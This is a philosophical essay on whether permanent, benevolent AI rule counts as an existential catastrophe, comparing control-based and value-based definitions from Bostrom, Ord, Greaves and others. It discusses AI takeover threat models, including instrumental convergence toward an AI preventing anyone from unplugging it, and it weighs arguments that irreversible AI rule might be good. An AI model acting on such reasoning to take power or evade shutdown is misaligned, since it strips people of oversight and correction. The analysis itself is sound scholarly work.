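# Does benevolent AI rule count as an existential catastrophe? Definitions by lost control and by lost value

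## What is the disagreement about?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. Human extinction is the standard example, though most people who use the term also apply it to some futures in which humans survive. Philosophers have used the term since the early 2000s to discuss the worst that new technology might do, and forecasters and lawyers now use it too, but their definitions differ. The choice of definition hardly matters for most scenarios. For example, a war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe on nearly any definition. But the choice matters a great deal for benevolent AI rule, in which an AI system holds final power over civilisation, no human can take that power back, and people do well under it.

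Suppose that an AI system decides the course of civilisation, setting the laws, which technologies people may build and how far they settle beyond Earth. No coalition of governments and rival machines could defeat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms for much of this debate, calls a technological lead of that size a "decisive strategic advantage". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, reports that he defines this as a lead large enough to take over the entire world. No parliament, court, company or army can overrule the AI, switch it off or replace it. Its aims match what people value. It is also good at achieving them, which is a separate assumption because a well-meaning ruler can be incompetent. People live long and comfortable lives, with plenty of room to choose their work, their friends and their beliefs. Everyone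 who understands the arrangement expects it to last.

The usual theory of advanced AI does not rule out benevolent AI rule. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) sets out the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The thesis allows for good aims as well as the dreadful ones it is mostly cited to warn about. The "instrumental convergence thesis", which the legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from Bostrom, holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, including kind ones. For example, an AI that wanted to protect people from pandemics for the next thousand years would have a reason to make sure that nobody could unplug it. Good aims alone therefore don't ensure that an AI would leave humans in charge. Reliably giving an AI good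 aims is a separate, unsolved technical problem.

### What the case leaves open

The description leaves out how the AI came to power. People might have voted for the arrangement after decades of argument, or it might have been in place before they knew about it. This difference matters to Joseph Carlsmith (2021). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he does not assume that humans should always keep power, and the loss he wants to avoid is one that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. Even a vote would settle less than it seems to, because the arrangement would still bind people born long after the voters had died.

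The description is also vague about how good this future is. "Prosperous" suggests a comparison with life today, and a world can be much better than today's while falling far short of the best that was possible. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length (10¹⁸ years of life, at roughly a hundred years each). If civilisation spreads through the reachable universe and most minds run on computers, his estimate is 10⁵² lives. An AI that only kept a billion people happy on Earth for as long as the planet stayed habitable would then achieve about one part in 10³⁶ of the larger total. This assumes that value simply adds up across lives, as Bostrom does to keep the discussion simple, and the larger estimate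 is very speculative. Still, the base case as described includes both this AI and one that fills the galaxies with flourishing people, and there is no obvious reason to judge them the same way.

The people living through the transition to AI rule may have no way of checking whether the AI is benevolent. They could ask it for a preview of its plans, but *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains why this might not help. The future is too big to describe fully in a conversation, so the AI has to summarise. If it has misunderstood what people value, and does not know how, it will not know which details to mention. Bostrom adds a difficulty that remains even with a perfectly reliable machine. Given a genie that would grant any wish for the future, humanity could still choose a future that looked the most desirable at the time but was in fact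 dismal. The base case stipulates that the AI is benevolent, whether or not anyone had good grounds for believing it beforehand.

### The basic words

An AI system is aligned when its objectives match our own. This definition doesn't depend on how much power the system has, so a program that sorts someone's email and a machine that runs the planet may both be aligned. It also doesn't specify whose objectives "our own" are, which matters much more for a machine that runs the planet than for an email program.

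An AI can be a "sovereign" in Bostrom's sense without ruling anyone. *Superintelligence* distinguishes several types of advanced AI, including oracles, which only answer questions, and genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgement, in pursuit of aims that may be very long-range. Pablo's entry *Sovereign AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum defines it in nearly the same terms. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would also be a sovereign. The AI in the base case is a sovereign that also governs.

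Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" narrowly to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. If people willingly hand over power, that is not a takeover in this sense, so the base case may or may not involve one.

Disempowerment is the broader notion. It means that humans lose power, whether over their own lives or over the direction of civilisation, and it can happen without a seizure of power. For instance, AI might make the world too complicated for people to understand well enough to steer. Bales calls humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops "disenfranchisement". This is what happens in the base case, where people still run their own daily lives. He mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad. That may depend on who loses the power, and he remarks that a cruel dictator losing control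 of a society is a different case from a democracy losing it.

Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, is very unlikely ever to change. People can live in such a state without knowing it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent from the day the dictators took over. Only their inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and people hope, reasonably given what they know, that the regime will fall in their lifetimes. In the base case, too, lock-in depends on how secure the AI's position actually is, which the public could overestimate or underestimate.

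### Why the concept is wider than extinction

Humanity does not die out under benevolent AI rule, so the case can only be an existential catastrophe if the term covers more than extinction. The term has had this broader meaning from early on. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called the worst harms "terminal", meaning that they either kill the victims or cripple them irreversibly. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with terminal harm, which, as the prison example shows, the victims can survive.

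A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, best shows why such different things are grouped together. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would cut off perhaps a billion years of further history. If he was right, most of what makes extinction so bad is the loss of the future. An event that leaves people alive but without that future would then be bad for the same reason, and possibly to a similar degree. Bostrom therefore describes three other types of failure, none of which requires humanity to die out, as being of "comparable seriousness"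 to extinction.

Greaves reaches the same conclusion by trying to make an extinction-based definition work. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. The loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if descendants or successors with the same morally important traits carry on, whether on Earth or elsewhere. She therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". But this still leaves out several outcomes that worry people who study such risks. A war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the planet can support. Or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control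 of the world and make most future people live very badly.

People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, which is another reason not to define existential catastrophe by extinction alone. On some views in population ethics, it is no great loss if future people never exist, and early extinction may also not count as a disaster on views that put heavy weight on preventing suffering. Greaves points out that people who hold such views would probably still want a word for something like permanent global tyranny.

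### Control or value

Once "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction, anyone defining it has to say which other losses count. In the permanent dictatorship, nearly everyone has lost any say over the future and nearly everyone is miserable, so people can call it an existential catastrophe without deciding which of these makes it one. Under benevolent AI rule, the misery is gone but the loss of control is complete, since not even a dictator has a say.

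Under a control-based definition, humanity's permanent loss of power over its future is enough for an existential catastrophe. Under a value-based definition, an existential catastrophe is a large loss of value, of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability) or of valuable potential. Benevolent AI rule is therefore a catastrophe under the first definition, even if everyone is happy, but may be a success under the second, possibly an enormous one. The stay-at-home AI described above, however, might count as a catastrophe under the value-based definition too. Greaves mentions "friendly" advanced AI as a possible example of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it, though a friendly AI need not rule. The most influential definitions, Bostrom's and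 Toby Ord's, are based on the destruction of humanity's "potential", which can be understood in terms of either control or value.

Writers on AI risk can usually ignore this disagreement because the AI they have in mind is not benevolent. Bales, for example, assumes for the purposes of his argument that the AI systems' goals will not involve respect for human flourishing. If an indifferent or hostile AI takes over, people lose control and can also expect to lose most of what they value, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under both definitions.

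### What hangs on the word

The definition of "existential catastrophe" matters because people use the term to set priorities. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to choose whatever gives the best chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious policy leaves a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance that humans go on governing themselves tolerably well. A bold policy cuts the chance of extinction to 2 per cent, but it brings a 60 per cent chance of benevolent AI rule and leaves only a 38 per cent chance of human self-government. If benevolent AI rule is a catastrophe, the chance of an OK outcome is 90 per cent under the cautious policy and 38 per cent under the bold one. If it is not, the chances are 90 and 98 per cent. The rule therefore favours the cautious policy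 under the first definition and the bold policy under the second, even though the facts and forecasts are the same.

People attach very high stakes to the term "existential catastrophe". Using only his smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This figure is based on lives that would otherwise never be lived, so it applies to a loss of control only if that loss is comparably bad.

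The choice of definition also affects probability estimates. Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it. The fifth is that AI systems will permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of all six being true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. A control-based definition makes the sixth claim automatically true, whereas under a value-based definition it depends on how such a future would go. Giving that claim a probability of 80 per cent instead of 100 per cent would lower the overall estimate by one-fifth. Researchers who ask experts for such probabilities face the same choice of definition when they word their questions.

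The issue is more practical in law and policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues for an international obligation to regulate AI. It describes the danger of a superintelligent system whose aims threaten human interests and before which humanity may be "utterly helpless". That scenario involves both threat and helplessness, so a lawyer doesn't need to choose between them, but someone drafting a treaty would. A duty to prevent human helplessness before AI would prohibit benevolent AI rule, while a duty to prevent AI systems from harming human interests might well permit it.

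## Do Bostrom's and Ord's definitions count it as a catastrophe?

Bostrom's first definition of an existential risk, from 2002, covers outcomes that would either end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity survives under benevolent AI rule, so only a loss of potential could make it a catastrophe. The change is permanent and certainly drastic. Whether it curtails humanity's potential is much less clear, since people might achieve more with a kind and immensely capable ruler than without one.

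Bostrom says that people who survive a terminal harm lose most of their chance of "the sort of life they aspire to", so whether a harm is terminal depends partly on what its victims want. Most people in the base case live much as they would like to, so by that standard they suffer no terminal harm. The exceptions are those who aspire to take part in running civilisation. Bostrom also gives permanent enslavement as an example of terminal harm, but doesn't discuss whether a kind master would make a difference.

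The 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", humanity dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a civilisation whose members far exceed today's human limits. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation is confined to an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. An AI that kept everyone comfortable but forbade them to enhance themselves would produce a crunch, and one that imposed a single pleasant way of life on the whole galaxy might produce a shriek. But an AI could rule just as absolutely and leave room for every kind of good life, so absolute rule by an AI does not by itself fall into any of the four classes.

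Bostrom writes that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. This suggests that he cares about value here rather than control. If even extinction has to be bad to count, it would be odd for a loss of control to count whether or not it was bad.

### Bostrom's definition of 2013

In 2013 Bostrom reworded his definition, which Greaves thinks is probably the most cited in the field. An existential catastrophe is now either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" still refers to intelligent life from Earth. The word "desirable" is new, and it matters for an AI ruler. An AI that made nuclear war impossible forever would close off a huge number of futures, but hardly any desirable ones.

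The 2013 paper also introduces four new classes of existential risk, based on technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity (human extinction) or survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation). It might reach maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed (flawed realisation). Or it might reach maturity with good prospects that a later development permanently ruins (subsequent ruination).

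Benevolent AI rule is not extinction, but it could involve permanent stagnation, depending on how the AI treats technology. For example, an AI might cure every disease and keep the peace but hold civilisation at roughly the level of the 2050s because it considered anything more advanced too dangerous. This would count as permanent stagnation even if people agreed with the AI. The case is harder to classify if the AI has mature technology itself but doesn't let people use it, because whether humanity has then reached maturity depends on whether the AI is part of humanity.

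Flawed realisation is the class that best fits a bad version of AI rule. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later. A flaw that the AI does not recognise meets this condition, because no human can overrule the AI. He uses "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the value that was otherwise achievable can now come about. An AI that fills the galaxies with flourishing people clearly avoids a dismal outcome. The stay-at-home AI, which keeps a billion people happy on Earth and goes no further, falls short by an enormous margin if Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives is anywhere near right and value adds up across lives, even though the people on Earth may be equally happy in both cases.

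Bostrom accepts that calling a future a flawed realisation requires a value judgement. Someone could therefore argue that self-government is so valuable that any future without it is dismal, however pleasant. But they would have to defend this as a claim about value, because the definition alone does not imply that losing control is enough for an existential catastrophe.

Subsequent ruination would apply to an AI that ruled well for ten thousand years and then went wrong. The base case excludes this by assuming that the AI succeeds, but in a real case it would be one of the main worries, since nobody could step in. Even then, the catastrophe would date from the AI's failure, whereas under a control-based definition it would date from ten thousand years earlier, when humans lost the ability to overrule the AI.

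### Could a single ruling power be a good outcome?

Bostrom uses "singleton" as a neutral term for a single power at the top of the world order. In *Superintelligence*, he allows that a singleton might be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that rival powers struggle to solve. Whether that is good depends on what the singleton does with its position.

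He also discusses at length which goals a sovereign AI should have. One candidate, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then to act on that. Bostrom sees great danger in getting the goals wrong, but there would be little point in choosing them carefully if AI rule were a catastrophe whatever they were. Greaves takes her example of friendly AI as a possible existential eucatastrophe from *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which Bostrom wrote with Luke Muehlhauser. That paper opens with the prediction that humans will not always steer the future.

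Bostrom's wording also leaves open whose potential matters. He refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. An AI built on Earth is also intelligent and Earth-originating. Greaves considers a case where an AI without feelings replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, even though humans would have lost their lives as well as their power. Anyone who agrees with her about this case would find it hard to object to benevolent AI rule just because humans lose control.

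Still, none of this would make it safe to build such an AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because the people involved could not be sure at the time that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know this was impossible. By the same reasoning, switching on an AI that turned out to be benevolent could have been an existential risk, even if no catastrophe followed.

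### Ord and the dystopia that people want

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because it would destroy that potential. Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 definition.

Ord writes that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes three types of catastrophe by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). People and civilisation both survive in the base case, so it would count only if it were a dystopia. That description does not fit well, because long, comfortable lives with plenty of personal freedom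 seem to have at least some value.

However, Ord does not think that a dystopia has to be unpleasant. He divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but people can't coordinate to get out of it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an example in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates this but goes along with it for fear of the others. In an enforced dystopia, a minority wants the arrangement and imposes it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want it.

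If most people are glad of benevolent AI rule, it could only be a dystopia of the desired type. There are convincing examples of this type, though it might sound like a contradiction. Ord mentions worlds that never recognise some serious injustice and so perpetuate it for ever. Bostrom has described a future in which people gradually hand everything over to digital minds that are brilliant and productive but not conscious. These minds might insist that they were conscious and that life was wonderful, even though they experienced nothing.

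The category shows that people's contentment doesn't determine whether an outcome is a catastrophe. The AI in the base case aims at what people value, but people can value the wrong things, and the more faithfully the AI served those values, the more firmly it would entrench the mistake. If most people in 1750 had received a permanent AI ruler that did exactly what they wanted, it might have preserved slavery. One installed today might preserve practices that our descendants would have been ashamed of, such as the way we treat farm animals.

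A desired dystopia can also be a future whose only fault is missed opportunity. Suppose everyone from now on enjoys the living standards of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who judges a future by its total happiness, might still call this a dystopia because far more happiness was achievable, though on most other views "dystopia" would be a strange name for it.

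Contentment is not enough for success, but that does not show that benevolent AI rule is a failure. A critic who counts it as one has to say what is missing, which might be justice, consciousness, scale or self-government. In each case, the critic is objecting to the loss of something of great value.

### What Ord says about losing control

Ord sounds more concerned about control itself in his chapter on AI. The post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints the main part, where he writes that humanity currently controls its own fate. If enough humans wanted to, we could choose any of a wide variety of futures, which chimpanzees and blackbirds can't do. He argues that an AI that surpassed us in nearly every domain might take control of the future from us, because we would otherwise interfere with its plans.

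He then considers a takeover that humanity survives. This "could easily be an existential catastrophe nonetheless", because humanity would have permanently given up its control over the future. Our fate would depend on how a small number of people had set up the computer system. He adds, importantly for the base case, that if we are lucky, "this could leave us with a good or decent outcome", but we could just as easily end up with a deeply flawed or dystopian future for ever.

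Ord's wording is cautious enough to support either kind of definition. He says that permanent loss of control "could easily be" a catastrophe, which suggests that it might not be one. He also allows for a lucky outcome, but luck couldn't prevent a catastrophe if losing control were enough to count as one. On the other hand, he explains why such a takeover could be a catastrophe by pointing to the loss of control, before he discusses how good or bad the outcome is. The most natural reading is that he considers lost control very dangerous but not catastrophic by definition. He also mentions a slower route, in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems and more and more of the future serves "inhuman values", so that case also combines lost power with bad aims.

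Elsewhere in the chapter, Ord uses "control" in a broad sense. He lists ways humanity might hope to retain control after building AI more intelligent than itself. One is to make systems that always obey human commands. Another is to make systems that are free to do what they want but have goals perfectly aligned with ours, so that "in crafting their ideal future they craft ours too". The second is very close to benevolent AI rule. If it counts as retaining control, Ord would not regard the base case as a loss of control.

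This is easier to accept if control means getting the future we want. If enough people changed their minds about that future, a perfectly aligned AI would presumably change its plans, so the situation would still meet Ord's test that enough humans could select a different future if they wanted to. It would not meet the test if the AI had learned people's values once and stuck to them. Even if the AI kept listening, though, people would get their way only because the AI still aimed to give them what they wanted, and they would have no remedy if it stopped.

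Another passage suggests that Ord places a high value on human agency. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the extract from the chapter published in Nautilus, he warns that a flawed attempt to give an AI human values could lead to "the disempowerment of With Folded Hands". In that 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots built to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding almost everything worth doing. In the book, Ord presents this as a society that gets some things right but neglects or misunderstands a crucial value. Disempowerment is therefore a fault in the robots' rule because it leaves out something people care about. The people in the base case have much more freedom than Williamson's characters, so it isn't obvious that Ord's complaint applies to them.

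### Three readings of "potential"

Ord does not define potential exactly. In a note that Carlsmith quotes, he calls this "a deliberate choice" and leaves the matter to future work. He thinks of humanity's potential as depending on the set of futures possible for it, but does not say how.

Potential can't simply be the number or variety of futures open to us. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari points out that many of those futures contain genocide, war and mass suffering. If losing any open future were a loss of potential, extinction would be bad partly because it prevented these. Her simplest repair is to count only the good futures. Benevolent AI rule then looks much better, because most of the futures it prevents may be ones that nobody should want.

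Maheshwari also asks how anyone would know that humanity had fulfilled its potential. The question matters because fulfilling a potential closes off options, just as destroying it does. Someone who trains as a surgeon gives up becoming a concert pianist, but we don't usually say that the training destroyed their potential. If the AI is carrying out one of the best futures humanity could have had, its rule might fulfil humanity's potential even though no alternatives are left.

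Greaves examines three ways of measuring the potential in a set of futures. The simplest, which Ord suggests, is to equate potential with the value of the best future still possible. An existential catastrophe would then be an event after which the best possible future is much worse than the best one possible before.

Greaves has two objections to this best-future reading. The first is that hardly anything becomes literally impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so if the reading is taken literally, even extinction would not be a catastrophe. The definition could count only realistic possibilities, but deciding which ones are realistic means considering their probabilities.

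Her second objection uses a case that she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future was worth 100 before the takeover and that life under the regime is worth nothing. On the best-future reading, humanity's potential is still 100, because people might escape and achieve the best future. But a 99 per cent chance of permanent tyranny is surely enough for an existential catastrophe. If the regime did fall, Greaves would describe this as a catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe, which seems much more sensible than saying that the takeover was not very terrible.

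For the same reason, the best-future reading fails to count some AI rule as a catastrophe when it should. It rightly excludes the rule of the AI that fills the galaxies, which is bringing about a future close to the best. But it also excludes the rule of the stay-at-home AI, because that AI has the technology to settle other planets, nothing outside it prevents this, and there may be some tiny chance that it will change its mind. On this reading, humanity's potential would remain intact even while the AI wasted nearly all of it.

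Greaves prefers to equate potential with expected value, so that each future counts in proportion to its probability. If tyranny is worth 0 and the alternative is worth 100 but has a 1 per cent chance, the expected value is 1. The dictatorship then counts as a catastrophe, even though good futures are still possible, because so much probability has moved from very good futures to very bad ones. She argues that a definition in terms of potential is then equivalent to one in terms of expected value, and that it would be less confusing to drop the word "potential".

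On the expected-value reading, whether benevolent AI rule is a catastrophe depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human self-government had an even chance of producing a future worth 60 or one worth nothing, for an expected value of 30. If an AI takes over and reliably delivers a future worth 40, the expected value rises by a third. The takeover is then an improvement, even though 40 is far less than the 60 that people might have achieved by themselves. If the AI delivers a future worth only 2, it has destroyed more than nine-tenths of the expected value and the takeover is a catastrophe on any reasonable threshold, though people might be perfectly happy in both cases.

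The remaining reading, also from Ord's note, equates potential with the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. This is closer to what we usually mean by potential. A lazy but gifted student has great potential because of what she would achieve if she worked, even if she is unlikely to.

This best-policy reading sets a much higher standard for an AI ruler. In the last example, the future was worth 30 in expectation because people were likely to make serious mistakes, but it might have been worth 95 if they had made none. An AI that delivers 40 has improved on what humans would probably have done, but it has destroyed 58 per cent of what they could have expected at their best. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might require a loss of 90 per cent, though she also considers 50 per cent reasonable. The AI's rule would count as a catastrophe at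 the 50 per cent threshold but not at the 90 per cent one.

Greaves rejects the best-policy reading because it leaves out scenarios that the definition needs to include. Many scenarios, such as permanent dictatorship, are existential catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to behave well after them. If everyone followed the best policy, the dictators would step down or start ruling decently, so on this reading the dictatorship has barely reduced humanity's potential.

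Her objection works because dictators are human. An AI ruler may not be, and then assuming that humans behave perfectly would not help, because no human policy can dislodge it. The best-policy reading would therefore count a cruel AI as a catastrophe but not an equally cruel human regime with the same technology. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to the victims. The reading can treat the two rulers alike only if it assumes that the AI also follows the best policy, and then the cruel AI would not count as a catastrophe either.

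### Open to whom?

Carlsmith identifies the same difficulty in a footnote about futures that are "open". If openness has nothing to do with probability, he argues, then very good futures are still open to a totalitarian regime or a ruling AI, because it could choose them if it wanted to. In the same sense, it is open to him to jump out of a window, even though he isn't going to. An AI that despised humans and intended to pave over the Earth would still have the power to build a paradise instead. If that power keeps paradise open, a hostile takeover destroys no potential. That can't be right for a definition that people use mainly to talk about hostile takeovers.

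Bringing in probability solves this, as it does for Greaves, but Carlsmith is wary of the drawbacks. People would need to estimate the future's current expected value before they could say whether something had drastically reduced it. News alone could also count as a catastrophe, because the expected value of the future would fall sharply if astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought. As a compromise, Carlsmith's working definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along which human civilisation "could realistically develop". Under benevolent AI rule, the only realistic trajectories are the ones the AI would choose, which are very good or fairly good depending on the AI.

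Another solution is to count a future as part of humanity's potential only if humans can bring it about. The hostile AI could create a paradise, but the people living under it can do nothing to bring one about. Their potential is gone, so the takeover correctly counts as a catastrophe, and we don't need to estimate what the AI is likely to do.

But it gives the same answer for the benevolent AI, because the people in the base case can't bring about a different future for civilisation either. If humanity's potential consists of the futures that humans can bring about by their own choices, it has fallen to almost nothing, and would have done so even if the AI were carrying out the best possible future. On this reading, Ord's definition is control-based, and benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe however well people fare.

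The answer depends heavily on whether humans must achieve a future themselves or can simply receive it. Someone might say that a future is open to humans as long as it is compatible with everything they can do. The AI's splendid future is compatible with anything that powerless people do, so it would still be open to them, and benevolent AI rule would keep its value. The control-based verdict follows only if humans must be able to produce the future themselves.

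Some of what Ord writes supports this stricter view. He measures our potential by what all humans together can achieve, and people who are merely given a future haven't achieved it. He also hopes that humanity will one day take its time choosing a future, in what he calls the Long Reflection, which would be pointless if an AI had already chosen. But he describes lost potential as being stuck with bad futures, and he allows that an AI takeover might turn out well. Ord doesn't settle the question, and his note suggests that he didn't mean to.

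Ord writes that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can try to do what is best. An AI ruler might respond to moral reasons better than we do. It would then be part of humanity in Ord's sense, and every future open to it would be open to a part of humanity. If the AI only pursued fixed goals and could not respond to moral reasons, it would not be part of humanity, and humanity would have lost control to something else. Whether humanity had lost control would therefore depend on whether the AI could respond to moral reasons, which has little to do with how much power anyone else has.

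Requiring that biological humans hold the options avoids this result, but a permanent world dictatorship would meet that requirement as long as the dictator was human. Permanent dictatorship is a standard example of existential catastrophe, so a control-based reading should count it as one. To do that, the reading has to require that humans hold the options together, or at least that a large number of them do.

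They may not hold them together even now. Maheshwari is interested in Ord's suggestion that humanity could be a single group agent, with interests and a character of its own, but she doubts that it currently qualifies. Companies and states have procedures for making decisions as a group, but humanity as a whole seems to have none. If control requires such a procedure, humanity can't lose control to an AI, because it has never had control. If control only requires that enough people could change the course of civilisation by acting together, humanity has it today and would lose it under AI rule, except perhaps where the AI would change course whenever enough people wanted it to.

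## What do definitions by lost value say?

Five years before *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote a definition that doesn't use the word "potential". In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The definition has no condition about who holds power, so benevolent AI rule is a catastrophe only if it makes the future much worse than people could otherwise have expected.

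They reached this definition by thinking about two totalitarian regimes. The first takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion by mass surveillance and leaves no chance of escape. After thousands of years a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. It works less well for a second regime, from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping (Greaves's dictatorship with an escape hatch is a similar case). If people do escape, their loss of potential wasn't permanent, so it is odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But we should want to prevent it for the same reasons as any other existential catastrophe, so it also seems odd to exclude it.

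A definition by expected value avoids this problem because expected value can fall by degrees. The takeover destroys most of it, whether or not anyone later escapes. If the last escape route then closes, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second existential catastrophe. It destroys much less expected value than the takeover did, but most of what was left.

A successful escape would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", adapting J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of many fairy tales. They think the origin of life was probably one, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". The arrival of a benevolent AI ruler could also be a eucatastrophe if it improved humanity's prospects enough.

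### Value as it turns out and value as expected

Greaves asks whether a definition should use the value that an event actually destroys or the value that people could expect it to destroy. For benevolent AI rule, actual value is appealing because we ultimately care about how well the AI governs. But nobody could be certain of that until long afterwards, and a definition by actual value also counts some very innocent events as existential catastrophes. In Greaves's example, helping somebody across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children's descendants sets up a permanent tyranny.

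She thinks we could accept this result, because it wouldn't justify spending anything to stop people from helping pedestrians. Leaving the pedestrian on the kerb was just as likely to end in tyranny. Someone who dislikes the result might require the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. But most of the harm of an existential catastrophe comes in the ages that follow, so this rule would exclude the standard examples. It also wouldn't help us classify AI rule, because people might notice no difference on the day an AI took control. A better repair is to count only harm that follows fairly predictably from the event, but then it is simpler to use expected value from the start.

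In Greaves's version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

EV is the expected value of the future before the event, and EV(C) is what it would be if C happened. EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore all the expected value humanity has to lose, and α (alpha) is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to qualify. She accepts either 90 or 50 per cent for α.

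Measuring against painless extinction has two advantages. We don't need to decide which futures have a value of exactly zero, because only differences in value matter. The formula also leaves out value that doesn't depend on us, such as the happiness of aliens we never meet. But, as Greaves acknowledges, people who don't think extinction would be very bad need a different benchmark.

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. To explain why, she gives the far-fetched case of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering might outweigh everything that people could expect from the rest of history, but the future after 2200 is no worse than before. The condition applies to the loss of value, so the permanent loss of control in the base case doesn't satisfy it unless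 the future is also permanently worse.

### Bad news and bad events

The formula depends on what the future would be worth if C happened, which is ambiguous. Greaves shows why with "Secret lock-in", her case of a dictatorship that is permanent from the start, though only its inner circle knows. If the resistance later discovers that the dictatorship is permanent, it seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and that the resistance has only now learned of it.

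One way to calculate EV(C) is by conditioning, which means working out what someone should expect after learning that C has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resistance thinks the regime has a 10 per cent chance of being permanent. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 50 if it isn't, so expected value is 45. Anyone who learns that the resistance has found compelling proof of permanence should be almost sure that the regime is permanent. If the probability rises to 98 per cent, expected value drops to 1, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

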